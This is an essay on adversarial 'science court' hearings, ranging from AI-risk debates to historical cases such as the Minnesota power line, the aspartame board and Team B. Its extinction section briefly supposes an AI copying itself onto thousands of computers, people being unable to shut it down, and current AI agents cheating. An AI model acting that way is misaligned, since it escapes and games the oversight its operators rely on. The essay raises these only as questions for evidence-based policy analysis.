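| AI models give novices a dangerous amount of help. | Value-laden until somebody defines "dangerous" |
| Companies should withhold any model that might help novices make a weapon. | Value-laden |

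The sceptics would cite the completion rates to defend the claim of "no real help". The worried team would reply that so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed an effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also found that people with AI tended to get further through the procedures and did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

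A good referee would ask both teams to replace "no real help" with a number. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both teams could probably accept this estimate as a fair summary of the trial, which would resolve much of their disagreement about mid-2025 models, as Mazur would have predicted.

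The two teams could still argue about the standard of proof. In one task, growing human cells, 69% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. Chance would produce a gap that large 5.9% of the time, so by the usual convention the result is not significant. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, which is significant. A judge who reported only "significant" or "not significant" could support either team, depending on which participants the judge counted.

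Researchers could test the statement about late 2026 by repeating the trial with newer models. But the first trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February, and a similar delay would make the next answer out of date as well. Officials may never have the answer for the models people are using, even though each version of the question is answerable. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

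Nobody can run a trial to find out whether a novice will kill a thousand people, because that depends on whether somebody wants to, can obtain the materials and avoids the police. The participants in the 2025 trial didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory. The question resembles Weinberg's example of Kennedy and Khrushchev, since the answer may depend on a single person.

Whether a model is "dangerous" depends on how much risk people will accept. A 1.4-fold increase might seem small to somebody who expects very few attempts, and intolerable to somebody thinking about a pandemic. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful, but AI companies have to choose a level when they set thresholds for extra safeguards. If a company such as Anthropic treats a model as having reached a threshold because it can't rule that out, the company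 is being precautionary. The worried team could submit the company's test results as evidence, but it shouldn't submit the company's decision as a finding that the model helps people make weapons.

### Why extinction is harder to sort

Suppose the worried team submits the statement "AI will cause human extinction by 2100". This improves on Becker and Marino's first list by specifying an outcome and a date, but the only direct test is to wait, which doesn't help an official who has to decide now. All of Weinberg's difficulties also apply. Extinction can happen only once, so there is no failure rate to measure. Nobody can list every way it might happen, and the outcome depends on what particular companies and governments do.

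A referee would try to break the statement into smaller ones. Weinberg did something like this for nuclear reactors. Experts agreed that if every safety rod in a certain kind of reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless there were further safeguards. They disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together, which Weinberg considered a trans-scientific question. For AI, a referee might ask separately whether any system will ever copy itself onto thousands of computers and whether people could shut it down if it did. Computer-security specialists could study much of the shutdown question today.

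But the experts would soon disagree about how to sort the smaller statements. For example, they might disagree about whether cheating by current AI agents is evidence of how systems that are much more capable will behave. Those who think it is will expect experiments on current models to help answer the larger question of how the future systems will behave, while those who don't will think that question is unanswerable until the systems exist. The referee can't put the larger question in either category without taking a side in the dispute.

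The chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 may be quite different if governments restrict AI development, so an official deciding whether to restrict it needs an estimate that itself depends on the decision. By contrast, a chemical causes the same number of tumours in rats whether or not a government later bans it. The referee could ask each side for one estimate with restrictions and another without. But the experts would then have to predict how well governments would enforce the restrictions and whether other countries would follow, and many of them know no more about that than the official does.

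In the biological-weapons example, an official could set aside the unanswerable statement and still learn something useful from the others. With extinction, the unanswerable part is most of what the official wanted to know. A panel could accurately report "no finding" whether the risk was one in a million or one in three. Nobody has shown that AI will cause extinction or that it won't, so an official could use the same report to defend doing nothing or to defend a ban, depending on which side bears the burden of proof.

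Weinberg's reasoning suggests holding the hearing anyway, because opponents can press each other to say which parts of their estimates rest on evidence. An expert who puts the risk at 40% and one who puts it at 1% might each have to admit that no observation so far favours their figure over 10%.

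## What happened when science courts were tried

No government has run the full trial that Kantrowitz's task force wanted, and Jurs notes that nobody tested the proposal on a major real issue. But a governor offered a science court and failed to convene it. A federal agency held a very similar hearing over a sweetener, and enthusiasts have staged smaller ones at universities and online. These attempts are the best evidence on how to get both sides to attend and how much difference a ruling makes afterwards.

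### The Minnesota power line

In 1973 two electricity cooperatives announced plans for a 172-mile high-voltage line across western Minnesota. Federal agencies wouldn't let it follow the interstate highways, where they thought it would be unsightly, and state agencies ruled out wildlife areas. According to Physics Today's *DOE uses science-court concept; Minnesota does not* (1978), the utilities then proposed routes that cut diagonally across farmers' fields. In an interview on the Chicago radio station WFMT, the political scientist Paul Wellstone recalls that a young farmer, Jim Nelson, found out about the line by accident in June 1974 and began talking to his neighbours.

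Rudy Perpich became governor in December 1976. His staff thought the courts should decide how much compensation the farmers got, and the legislature should decide whether the utilities had followed the law in choosing the route. That left questions of health and safety, and in March 1977 Perpich publicly proposed a science court to deal with them. The Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to fund it.

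The utilities also wanted the court to consider only health and safety. The farmers wanted it to also consider whether the line was needed, whether it could go somewhere else, how it would affect farming, and whether the utilities should be able to take private land for it. They also wanted Perpich himself to be the judge, instead of a panel of scientists. In the spring of 1978, he rejected both of the farmers' proposals.

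*Farmers Topple Towers* (Tripp 1980) gives the view of one of the protesting farmers. Tripp writes that under the governor's plan, the court would have no legal power, and the farmers would have to stop protesting while it sat, but construction would continue. The line would be up by the time the judges reported. The farmers agreed to take part on the further condition that construction stop. The utilities refused, and no court ever met.

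The farmers' conditions make sense given what Perpich was offering. Even if the judges had found that the line's electric field might harm people, the towers would already have been standing, the finding would have had no legal force, and nobody would have heard the farmers' other objections. The farmers would have given up their protest, the only thing slowing the project, in return for very little.

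The utilities finished the line. Perpich sent in 150 highway patrolmen to protect the work, and opponents toppled thirteen towers. Tripp ran against him in the 1978 Democratic primary with Barry Casper, the physicist who had criticized how a science court would choose its questions. They won 20% of the vote.

Casper and Wellstone interviewed protesting farmers and concluded that health had never been their main reason for opposing the line. They thought the farmers talked about health so much partly because procedures such as environmental impact statements gave them an opening to do so, and partly because an uncertain danger helps to organise a protest. The farmers' main objection was to losing their land, without their consent, for a line they doubted was needed. They saw the proposed court as a forum for side issues. Ronnie Brooks, one of the governor's assistants, told Physics Today that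 health and safety were by far the major issues people had voiced. That may be true, but it doesn't refute Casper and Wellstone, who were trying to explain why farmers voiced those issues and not others.

Casper and Wellstone wanted a much broader adversarial forum for disputes over technology. Kantrowitz had no objection to one, as long as a science court handled only the scientific part of a dispute, not values or competing ways of life. He thought the attempt failed because Perpich, as governor, couldn't make the two sides take part in a hearing they didn't want.

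Kantrowitz drew a contrast with the US Department of Energy, which had used a similar procedure in the spring of 1977 to evaluate eleven unconventional designs for fusion reactors. Each design had advocates, usually people who had helped develop it, and critics, who looked for weaknesses in the physics and engineering. A panel of mostly physicists and reactor specialists then scored each design. The department chose this method because it thought ordinary peer review would take too long.

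James Decker, who chaired the steering committee, was generally pleased with the result. He complained that some critics had misunderstood their role or not taken it seriously enough. But he also saw critics change sides, which a lawyer can't do in the middle of a trial, when the advocates produced convincing evidence. The department could announce that it would run the evaluation this way, and scientists who hoped for its support had good reason to cooperate.

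The fusion hearing was also an easier case because nobody was destroying reactors in protest. Banks, who studied the Minnesota attempt, concluded that a science court could help with narrow regulatory disputes among scientists, but not once a dispute had reached the public. Both cases fit that rule, but two cases can't establish it, and they fit Kantrowitz's explanation equally well.

### Why one side stays away

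Mazur noticed a pattern that explains part of what went wrong in Minnesota. Whenever people tried a procedure like a science court, the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part and the winning side had to be talked into it. The winners seemed to think that a hearing couldn't improve their position and might damage it. Mazur concluded that such disputes are primarily political and only secondarily scientific, if they are scientific at all.

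He had seen only a handful of cases, and had helped with some of them himself, but the incentive is easy to understand. He quotes similar advice about patent disputes, that the owner of a doubtful patent should avoid an expert arbitrator, who will see how weak it is, and take a chance with a judge who doesn't know the technology. By that logic, competent scientist judges would make a side that knows its evidence is poor even less willing to take part. A side with good evidence may also refuse if it is already getting what it wants.

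Who benefits from a hearing also depends on whether the disputed work can continue in the meantime. The Minnesota utilities could keep building, so every month of argument helped them. An AI company would benefit similarly if it could keep training more capable models while a court considered whether they were dangerous. If a legislature was about to ban the work, the company would probably ask for a hearing itself, to delay the ban.

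The threat of a hearing is sometimes enough to bring about agreement. In early 1977 the editor of the Journal of the National Cancer Institute proposed a science court on the routine use of X-rays to screen women for breast cancer. According to Physics Today, he found that the possibility led the relevant medical societies to agree on guidelines. A government can also give a company a reason to attend by holding up the disputed product until the hearing is over, which is roughly what happened with aspartame.

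### The aspartame board

The company G. D. Searle wanted to sell aspartame, a sweetener about 180 times as sweet as sugar, in the United States. American law requires a company to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it markets a new food additive. The FDA approved aspartame for some dry foods, such as breakfast cereals and powdered drinks, in July 1974.

The objectors were John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied how certain amino acids poison the brains of animals, and James Turner, a lawyer, together with a consumer group. They feared that aspartame would damage children's brains. The law entitled them to a formal hearing, but they waived it on condition that the FDA set up a Public Board of Inquiry of three qualified scientists from outside the agency. The FDA had never used this procedure before, according to its *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision*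 (1981). Searle agreed to keep aspartame off the market for the time being.

The objectors had lost in 1974, so it fits Mazur's pattern that they wanted a new hearing. Searle soon needed one too, because the FDA suspended its approval of aspartame in December 1975, after investigators questioned the quality of the company's animal research. The agency and a group of university pathologists then audited 15 of the aspartame studies. GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that the pathologists found minor discrepancies but few, if any, that would significantly affect the results. The audit delayed the board by several years, but it checked whether researchers had recorded the data honestly, which opposing advocates can't easily do while arguing in a hearing room about what a study means.

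Olney, Searle and the FDA's Bureau of Foods each nominated people for the board. From these nominees, the acting commissioner chose Walle Nauta, a brain scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as chairman, along with Peter Lampert, a pathologist in San Diego, and Vernon Young, a nutritional biochemist at MIT.

While the FDA was drafting the questions, Olney raised a new concern, that aspartame might cause brain tumours. The Bureau of Foods disagreed with him, but the commissioner added the issue anyway. The board later rejected the objectors' original complaint, so aspartame would have passed if the agency had refused to add the tumour issue.

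The final agenda had three questions. The first was whether aspartame, alone or together with the flavouring glutamate, posed a risk of brain damage, intellectual disability or hormonal disturbance. The second was whether it might cause brain tumours in rats. The third was whether the FDA should allow aspartame in food and, if so, under what conditions. Under Kantrowitz's proposal, the judges would have answered only the first two.

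The board heard three days of testimony, from 30 January to 1 February 1980, mostly from Olney, Searle and the Bureau of Foods. Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, writes that scientists, not lawyers, did all the questioning. Some observers called it a kind of science court, but to others it seemed more like a seminar because nobody argued for a particular policy. The parties then sent in written briefs, and the board announced its decision that October.

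### A split finding and a partial reversal

The board agreed with Searle on brain damage. One worry was phenylalanine, an amino acid in aspartame. It occurs in ordinary protein, but people with the inherited disorder phenylketonuria can't process it properly, and high levels over a long period damage the brain. The danger level is about 100 micromoles per decilitre of blood plasma for most people and 50 for a pregnant woman, because her fetus has twice her level.

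In one test, adults took as much aspartame at once as a very heavy user was likely to consume in a day. Their phenylalanine level rose from 6 to 11, which is normal after a meal. To reach 50, a 60-kilogram person would have to drink about 24 litres of sweetened drink at once. The board reached a similar conclusion about aspartic acid, the other amino acid in aspartame, even though it based the danger level on infant mice, the most sensitive animals known. People with phenylketonuria still had to avoid the product, and the board thought a warning on the label would protect them.

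The rat tumours were harder to interpret because some rats develop brain tumours without eating any aspartame, and the parties disagreed about how many. The normal rate was below 1% in the published studies that the board relied on, but about 2% among the rats in Searle's experiments that had eaten no aspartame. The board thought this difference was too large for the main experiments to show that aspartame was safe. It also saw signs in one of them that higher doses produced more tumours, and that the tumours appeared earlier. It concluded that aspartame might cause brain tumours, and withdrew the FDA's approval pending more animal tests.

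Searle, Olney and the Bureau of Foods each filed objections to some of the findings. In July 1981 a new FDA commissioner upheld the finding on brain damage and reversed the one on tumours. He relied heavily on data the National Cancer Institute had collected on untreated rats of the same strain, from the same supplier, some of them kept at the laboratory Searle had used. Eight of these 368 rats had brain tumours, compared with seven of Searle's 356 untreated rats. He also argued that a study reporting very few tumours was more likely to have missed some than a study reporting more was to have counted tumours that were not there.

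If about 2% was the normal rate, the obvious test was to compare the rats that ate aspartame with the untreated rats in the same experiment. Everyone agreed that this comparison showed no effect in one of the two main experiments. In the other, the commissioner found that the apparent effect of higher doses depended largely on a single tumour, which was of an unusual type, had appeared very early and probably had nothing to do with aspartame. The board's finding that tumours appeared sooner in rats given aspartame rested partly on factual errors.

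This part of the commissioner's reasoning is persuasive, and it shows that three eminent scientists can make mistakes after three days of opposing testimony. But he also cited a Japanese study that had arrived after the board's decision and seemed to show no increase in tumours. He acknowledged that the parties had not had a chance to critique it, and he treated it only as additional support. Still, an adversarial procedure loses some of its value if the final decision-maker can use evidence that the parties had no chance to challenge.

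### Who had to prove what

The law required Searle to establish that aspartame was safe, so neither the FDA nor Olney had to show that it was dangerous. The FDA's rules defined "safe" to mean that competent scientists were reasonably certain the substance was not harmful in its intended use. Congress had not asked for absolute proof because experts had told it this was impossible.

Olney and Turner argued that the data lay in a "grey area", showing neither that aspartame caused tumours nor that it was safe, and under this law anything in the grey area stays off the market. The board agreed that Searle had not met its burden of proof. The commissioner applied the same burden but decided that Searle had met it, because he thought the data now showed that aspartame was safe.

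If the burden of proof had been reversed and Olney had been required to prove harm, the board's finding that aspartame "might" cause tumours would not have kept it off the market. A science court that ruled only on the facts would have told the commissioner that nobody yet knew whether aspartame caused tumours. Under the food law, that uncertainty would have meant a ban, whereas most other chemicals would stay on sale despite the same uncertainty.

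GAO found that the commissioner had set up a panel of FDA staff to advise him, and that three of the five members who reviewed the tumour question didn't think Searle's studies had conclusively shown aspartame to be free of the risk. "Conclusively" is a stricter test than "reasonable certainty", so he could have accepted their doubts and still approved the product. But the legal standard referred to the minds of competent scientists, and most of the people the FDA had asked to consider the matter closely were not convinced. GAO found no evidence that anyone had pressured the commissioner, and the panel's members said he had received an adequate explanation of their concerns before he decided.

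### What the board's ruling was worth

The board had more formal power than a science court, since its decision would have stood if the commissioner had not intervened. But he could overrule it, and Jasanoff describes its scientific judgements as merely advisory. She thinks it did fairly well at identifying the disagreements and airing rival interpretations of the data, but less well at producing a scientific rationale with enough authority to guide policy. Critics suspected the members of bias because of their disciplines and institutions, even though both sides had been able to nominate candidates. Lawyers complained that the board's legal status was unclear and that its decision didn't cite the hearing record.

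The FDA extended its approval of aspartame to fizzy drinks in 1983 and refused the objectors another hearing. They sued that December, and in 1985 a federal appeals court upheld the agency. The court had to decide whether the FDA had acted lawfully, not whether aspartame causes tumours.

Scientists went on disagreeing about aspartame for some time. In its 1987 review, GAO published 69 researchers' answers to a questionnaire on the sweetener. Twelve had major concerns about its safety, and 28 named areas where they wanted more research. The manufacturer objected that the group didn't represent scientific opinion, and GAO conceded that it might not. Of the areas the researchers mentioned most often, only brain tumours had no studies under way, and that was the one subject on which the board had demanded new work.

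Later evidence has mostly supported the commissioner. In 2006 researchers at the National Cancer Institute, who had followed more than 470,000 older Americans, reported no link between aspartame in drinks and brain cancer. The European Food Safety Authority concluded in 2013 that aspartame was not a safety concern at the amounts people consumed. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "possibly carcinogenic", though it based this on limited evidence about liver cancer. Even if the board was wrong about the risk, it may have been right to ask for more tests, given what it knew in 1980.

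Jasanoff prefers less court-like methods, and contrasts the aspartame board with an expert panel on sulfites, preservatives that can cause severe allergic reactions. That panel first recommended warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, the food industry and scientists, it instead recommended banning sulfites in some foods, including the fresh produce in salad bars. The FDA followed the advice, and nobody seriously objected. The panel's willingness to change its recommendation is a point in its favour, but it also had an easier task, since doctors had already reported deaths from sulfites, whereas nobody could identify a person with a brain tumour caused by aspartame.

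The FDA also convened a board of inquiry on Depo-Provera, an injected contraceptive made by Upjohn. Multinational Monitor's *The Case Against Depo-Provera* (1985) reports that in October 1984, after a three-year review, the board recommended against approval. The board called most of the company's studies "uncoordinated" and "haphazard", and said that they gave no indication of the drug's long-term effects. As with aspartame, the company lost because the evidence was incomplete. The FDA approved the drug as a contraceptive in 1992.

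Eugene Garfield, the founder of the newspaper The Scientist, shared the critics' fear that a science court would have too much authority. But in an essay reprinted with *Can a Science Court Settle Controversies Between Scientists?* (1989), he also argued that a court without authority would be just another advisory panel, and he found it hard to imagine the losers "packing up [their] tent, and going home". The aspartame board had something of this weakness, since an official could overrule it and did so after its ruling had held up a product for nine months.

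### Hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth

With no federal test in prospect, Kantrowitz ran a few hearings at the University of California, Berkeley, and at Dartmouth College. They dealt with the health effects of chemicals that had leaked from a buried dump at Love Canal, in New York State, and with President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Mazur says they were conducted like college seminars, with the added rule that nobody could discuss policy. On Love Canal, for example, the experts could discuss whether the chemicals had made people ill, but not what the government owed the residents. Students, professors and members of the public attended, and most seemed to find the hearings educational.

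The hearing on the missile shield took place at Dartmouth on 24 May 1985. According to Mandel's *Star Wars* (1986), Edward Gerry, a member of a team advising Reagan on the technology, faced the physicist Richard Garwin, a critic of the plan. They spent the morning looking for statements both could accept and found fifteen. One was that no defence could work if the enemy was able to place space mines within lethal range of the defence's satellites. Another was that countermeasures were a fundamental problem. The two men had almost nothing left to argue about in the public session that afternoon, which astonished and slightly embarrassed Kantrowitz.

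Neither side gave up much by agreeing to these points. Supporters of the shield could accept that countermeasures were a problem because they believed research might solve it, and critics could accept that the research was going on. Greg Fossedal, a leading publicist for the plan, thought the real argument was political, over whether the country should build a shield that would stop some missiles but not all. Jay Lawrence, a physicist who opposed it, replied in effect that this question couldn't be neatly separated from the technical one, because how well a shield worked would depend on how the Soviet Union responded. No physicist could say what that response would be, so the hearing couldn't establish the most important fact in the dispute.

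Gerry and Garwin had also agreed to come. Experts who volunteer for a day of polite argument at a university, when no decision depends on it, are probably easier to reconcile than those who refuse. Mazur came to think universities were the right place for science courts, and advised against pushing them further for now.

### A $100,000 debate on the origin of COVID-19

A bet can also bring opponents together. The Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf founded Rootclaim, a project that compares rival explanations of an event by estimating how strongly each piece of evidence favours one over the other and multiplying the results. Rootclaim had concluded that the virus behind COVID-19 most likely came from a laboratory. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on his conclusions, and Peter Miller, who believed the virus had spread naturally from animals to people, accepted.

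They debated by video in three long sessions, about 15 hours in all, between late 2023 and early 2024. They agreed on two judges, one with a background in microbiology and the other an applied mathematician. As in Kantrowitz's plan, the judges knew enough science to follow the evidence but had no stake in the dispute. In February 2024 both ruled for Miller, giving written reasons and estimated odds that strongly favored a natural origin.

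The verdict was unanimous, but estimates of the odds varied widely. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a long account of the debate, compared the final estimates of six people who had followed it closely, including the debaters and the judges. The highest and lowest differed by more than twenty orders of magnitude, and by a factor of millions even without Miller's figure, which was partly a joke. One cause of such differences is that errors multiply. If somebody weighs twelve pieces of evidence and overrates each by a factor of three, the final odds will be off by a factor of more than 500,000. Estimates of AI risk that combine a long chain of separate judgements can go wrong in the same way.

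Rootclaim paid up but didn't change its mind. It objected that a live debate rewards whoever has the better command of detail, and Miller had prepared extremely thoroughly. It also argued that the judges had mishandled the probabilities. Many of the earliest known cases clustered around a market that sold wild animals, and Rootclaim thought the judges had treated this as much stronger evidence than was justified, given the chance of an explanation nobody had thought of.

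Losers usually find fault with the procedure, and Wilf had agreed to this one beforehand, but his first complaint is a fair one about any oral hearing. The second is about whether the judges reasoned correctly, which nobody can check against the truth because the origin of the virus is still disputed. The argument continued after the verdict. In January 2025 the Central Intelligence Agency, previously undecided, said with low confidence that a laboratory origin was more likely.

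The bet got two committed opponents to prepare for months and then answer each other for hours, which governments have rarely managed. But it worked because both men were keen to argue and could afford to lose. Neither the laboratory in Wuhan nor the Chinese government took part, and $100,000 would not have persuaded them to. They hold records that might have settled some of the disputed points, and neither Wilf nor Miller could make them release any.

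## Choosing the challengers: the Team B exercise of 1976

In 1976, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave three panels of critics the secret data that its own analysts had on Soviet nuclear forces and asked them for rival conclusions. Wilf and Miller had no such access to confidential evidence. People usually call the CIA exercise Team B, after its name for the critics, and it is the best-known attempt at competitive analysis. Much of the later argument about it concerns who chose the critics and why.

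### The official forecasts

A National Intelligence Estimate is the American intelligence agencies' joint judgement on a foreign question, written for the president and other senior officials. In the 1970s the agencies negotiated the text of each estimate, and an agency that disagreed could add a dissent. The Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA, then issued the estimate. The annual estimate of Soviet forces able to attack the United States could influence tens of billions of dollars of military spending.

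Its record was poor. Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, compares the forecasts with what the Soviet Union eventually built. Some of the largest errors were these:

| Official forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers (forecasts of 1955–57) | 700–800 | Never more than 150 |
| Intercontinental missiles by mid-1961 (forecast of 1957) | Up to 500 | 4 |
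| Intercontinental missiles by mid-1970 (forecast of 1964) | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| Intercontinental missiles by mid-1975 (forecast of 1965) | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |

In the 1950s the agencies had little information and tended to assume the worst. By the mid-1960s they had satellite photographs and could count missiles accurately, but they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, since the United States also wanted missiles mainly to deter an attack and had decided it needed more than a thousand.

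### The board that wanted more anxiety

By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, thought the estimates were still too mild. Its members included Edward Teller, a physicist who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, and John Foster, a former head of research at the Pentagon. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* records their argument with the estimate's drafters at a meeting on 4 December 1975. According to the latest estimate, it was possible but unlikely that the Soviet Union would come to seem the stronger nuclear power. Teller objected that this conveyed "an insufficient degree of anxiety". Another member, Leo Cherne, couldn't believe the document would leave any reader feeling tranquil.

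Foster wanted the agencies to report the worst and best cases that the data would support. George Carver, the official in charge of the estimates, replied that the agencies also had to tell policymakers what was most likely.

Much of the meeting was about missile accuracy. The United States kept a thousand Minuteman missiles in hardened underground silos, and a Soviet warhead had to land very close to a silo to destroy the missile inside. Satellites could photograph a Soviet missile site but couldn't show how well the missile's guidance system worked. The physicist Albert Latter had his own method for estimating the accuracy of one Soviet missile, but the agencies had examined the method and rejected it. Teller told the board that the disputed difference in accuracy mattered as much as making the warhead eight times more powerful. By the usual rule for attacks on silos, halving the average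 miss distance has about that effect. Foster said the evidence could support either the conclusion that the country had a serious problem or the conclusion that it had none.

### Colby's delay and Bush's consent

The board had asked President Ford for a "competitive analysis" in August 1975. William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, proposed that the board first examine the estimate his staff were already writing and then decide what to do. The heads of the intelligence agencies backed him unanimously, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). Colby also worried that what the board was telling Ford might give him "a very erroneous impression" of how accurate and serious the estimates were, as he wrote in *Briefing Notes Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Conflict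 Through the Mid 1980s*.

This only postponed the exercise. George H. W. Bush replaced Colby in January 1976. The board found weaknesses in the new estimate too, and in April it repeated its request. On 26 May Bush approved a draft of the rules with the words "Let her fly!! OK."

That note doesn't explain why he agreed, but the timing may be part of the reason. The State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis* records that a week earlier the CIA had released a report doubling its estimate of Soviet military spending. After that, it would have been awkward to insist that the agencies needed no outside check. Ford was also fighting for the Republican nomination against Ronald Reagan, who accused him of being soft on the Soviet Union, so refusing the board again could have hurt Ford politically.

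### The rules of the contest

Carver and a member of the board had worked out twelve rules, which Cherne sent to Bush in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*. The agencies, or "A Team", would write their annual estimate as usual. Bush would pick three issues and, for each, a "B Team" of experts. Each B Team would get all the government's information on its issue and write its own assessment separately, to the same deadline.

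The two sides would then exchange drafts and meet. The meeting was meant to make each side defend its use of the evidence in front of people who knew the subject equally well, and Cherne stressed in his letter that they were not to look for a compromise. Afterwards each side could revise its draft and write comments on the other's. The heads of the agencies would discuss the drafts and comments, again without seeking agreement. Bush would issue the official estimate, and selected readers would also get a separate volume with the B Teams' papers and both sides' comments.

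These rules have a lot in common with the science court, including separate cases, shared evidence and a confrontation between experts, but they had no judges. Under an earlier plan, described in the CIA's *Possible Revisions in the NIE Process*, a committee of senior officials would have compared the rival estimates with the official one. Under Cherne's rules, a panel of senior officials would review the experiment after it was over, but nobody would rule on disputed points before the papers went out.

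The sides also had different jobs. The A Team had to say what was most likely, while a B Team could argue for an alternative.

The three issues were the accuracy of Soviet missiles, Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and the objectives of the Soviet leadership.

### Who sat on Pipes's panel

The rules required Team B's members to have expert knowledge and a security clearance, and barred anyone working on the official estimate. An expert who thought the agencies exaggerated the Soviet threat would have qualified. But the advisory board took an active part in choosing the members, and the panel on Soviet objectives included no such person. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) describes the selection as deliberate and the panel's members as analysts known for "a more somber view" of the threat than the agencies took.

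Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the team. His core members were the professor William Van Cleave, Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation, and two retired generals, John Vogt and Daniel Graham. Graham had run the Pentagon's intelligence agency. The five advisers included Paul Nitze, who had negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear arms, and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young official at the government's arms control agency. According to Garthoff, some of the board members who had pressed for the exercise were at the same time helping to organise what became the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned against better relations with Moscow.

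According to the minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), the members agreed at their first meeting, on 18 August, to write a "lawyer's brief". A week later Pipes told them to see whether the data allowed a different estimate of the threat and, if so, to make the strongest possible case for it.

The panel's question was biased in the same direction. The panel had to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates suggested. When evidence is this patchy, people can make a good case for several incompatible conclusions, so Ford would learn little from a "yes" about which was true.

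The panel said that it had tried to look at the evidence objectively, and its members didn't agree about everything. In September Graham argued that the Soviet Union was building forces to fight a war, with deterrence as a fringe benefit. Vogt replied that Soviet leaders would rather avoid war. But nobody on the panel was assigned to argue that the estimates were right or were already too alarming. The members also had only twelve weeks, and admitted that their report suffered from haste.

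### What the panels claimed

The three panels met on 9 September to compare notes. Roland Herbst, speaking for the accuracy panel, explained that one couldn't tell a missile's accuracy from its design, because accuracy depended on the quality of the guidance system. There were no data on the guidance systems of two important new Soviet missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. The panel still believed that Soviet instruments were better than the official estimate assumed. This was partly a guess, as the agencies' figure must have been, but both sides could at least identify the information they lacked.

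Charles Lerch, of the air-defence panel, thought American bombers would have great difficulty getting through Soviet defences. His colleague Jim Drake said the defences could probably reduce an attacking force to 10% or 15% of its original size. Both complained that they had more data than they could evaluate in the time available.

Pipes's panel made a much broader argument. It accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. Most American officials saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they thought nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring an attack. The panel thought Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that they wanted enough superiority to make other countries give in without one. It wanted analysts to rely less on photographs and intercepted signals and more on Russian history and Soviet military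 writing. It warned that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

Ten short papers applied this view to particular weapons and programmes. The one on submarines shows the strength and the weakness of the approach. The United States kept many of its missiles on submarines that the Soviet navy couldn't find, and the agencies had concluded that it had little chance of learning to find them within ten years. Team B pointed out that the Soviet Union was spending heavily on ways to detect submarines without using sound, and that the agencies knew little about the results. It was fair to call a firm ten-year forecast overconfident. But the panel also found it hard to understand why no such system had appeared, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some. If failing to see a system can be evidence that it is hidden, no observation could reassure the panel.

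The CIA had doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending without changing its count of Soviet weapons. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told Ford that the agencies had underestimated Soviet spending and overestimated Soviet efficiency, and that this made no difference to the forces' strength. The panel's paper on the Soviet economy took the higher figure as a sign that the Soviet military could have whatever it wanted. But if the same weapons cost twice as much as previously thought, the economy was under more strain, and money was more likely to limit the build-up eventually.

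### How the claims fared

Team B expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but Garthoff gives the real number as 235. The panel also overestimated the Backfire's range. It argued that the aircraft could attack the United States, but the Soviet air force trained and based it for war in Europe and Asia, as the CIA had predicted. The panel also worried that the Soviets would convert their mobile SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range and make a breakthrough in finding submarines, but they did neither.

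The panel saw no reason to doubt that the Soviet Union could reach its civil defence goal of keeping casualties in a nuclear war below 10 million. Later CIA studies estimated about 40 million immediate casualties, including 15 million dead, even if the Soviets fully evacuated their cities and used all their shelters, and about 120 million without much preparation. Team B also described a relentless build-up, but Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of their military spending. The CIA concluded in 1982 that this spending had grown by about 2% a year since 1976, and that spending on weapons had hardly grown at all.

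The dispute over missile accuracy took longer to resolve. At first the accuracy panel seemed right. Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978 went better than the agencies expected, so the agencies raised their estimates of accuracy and predicted that the Minuteman force would be vulnerable by 1980 or 1981. Politicians began to talk about a "window of vulnerability". But by early 1984 the agencies had found that the new accuracy figures were too high, and in their next estimate they moved the date to the early 1990s. Garthoff concludes that Team B had overestimated the accuracy of both the SS-18 and the SS-19.

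Even an accurate attack on the silos would have left American submarines and many bombers able to strike back. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), by the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig, argues that the Soviets probably couldn't have gained anything politically from being able to launch such an attack, because its outcome would have been so uncertain.

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. He isn't neutral, since he worked on the official estimates in the 1950s and later on the arms control talks that Team B's members distrusted. But his figures come largely from declassified estimates and a later internal CIA study, and the forecasts he lists did fail.

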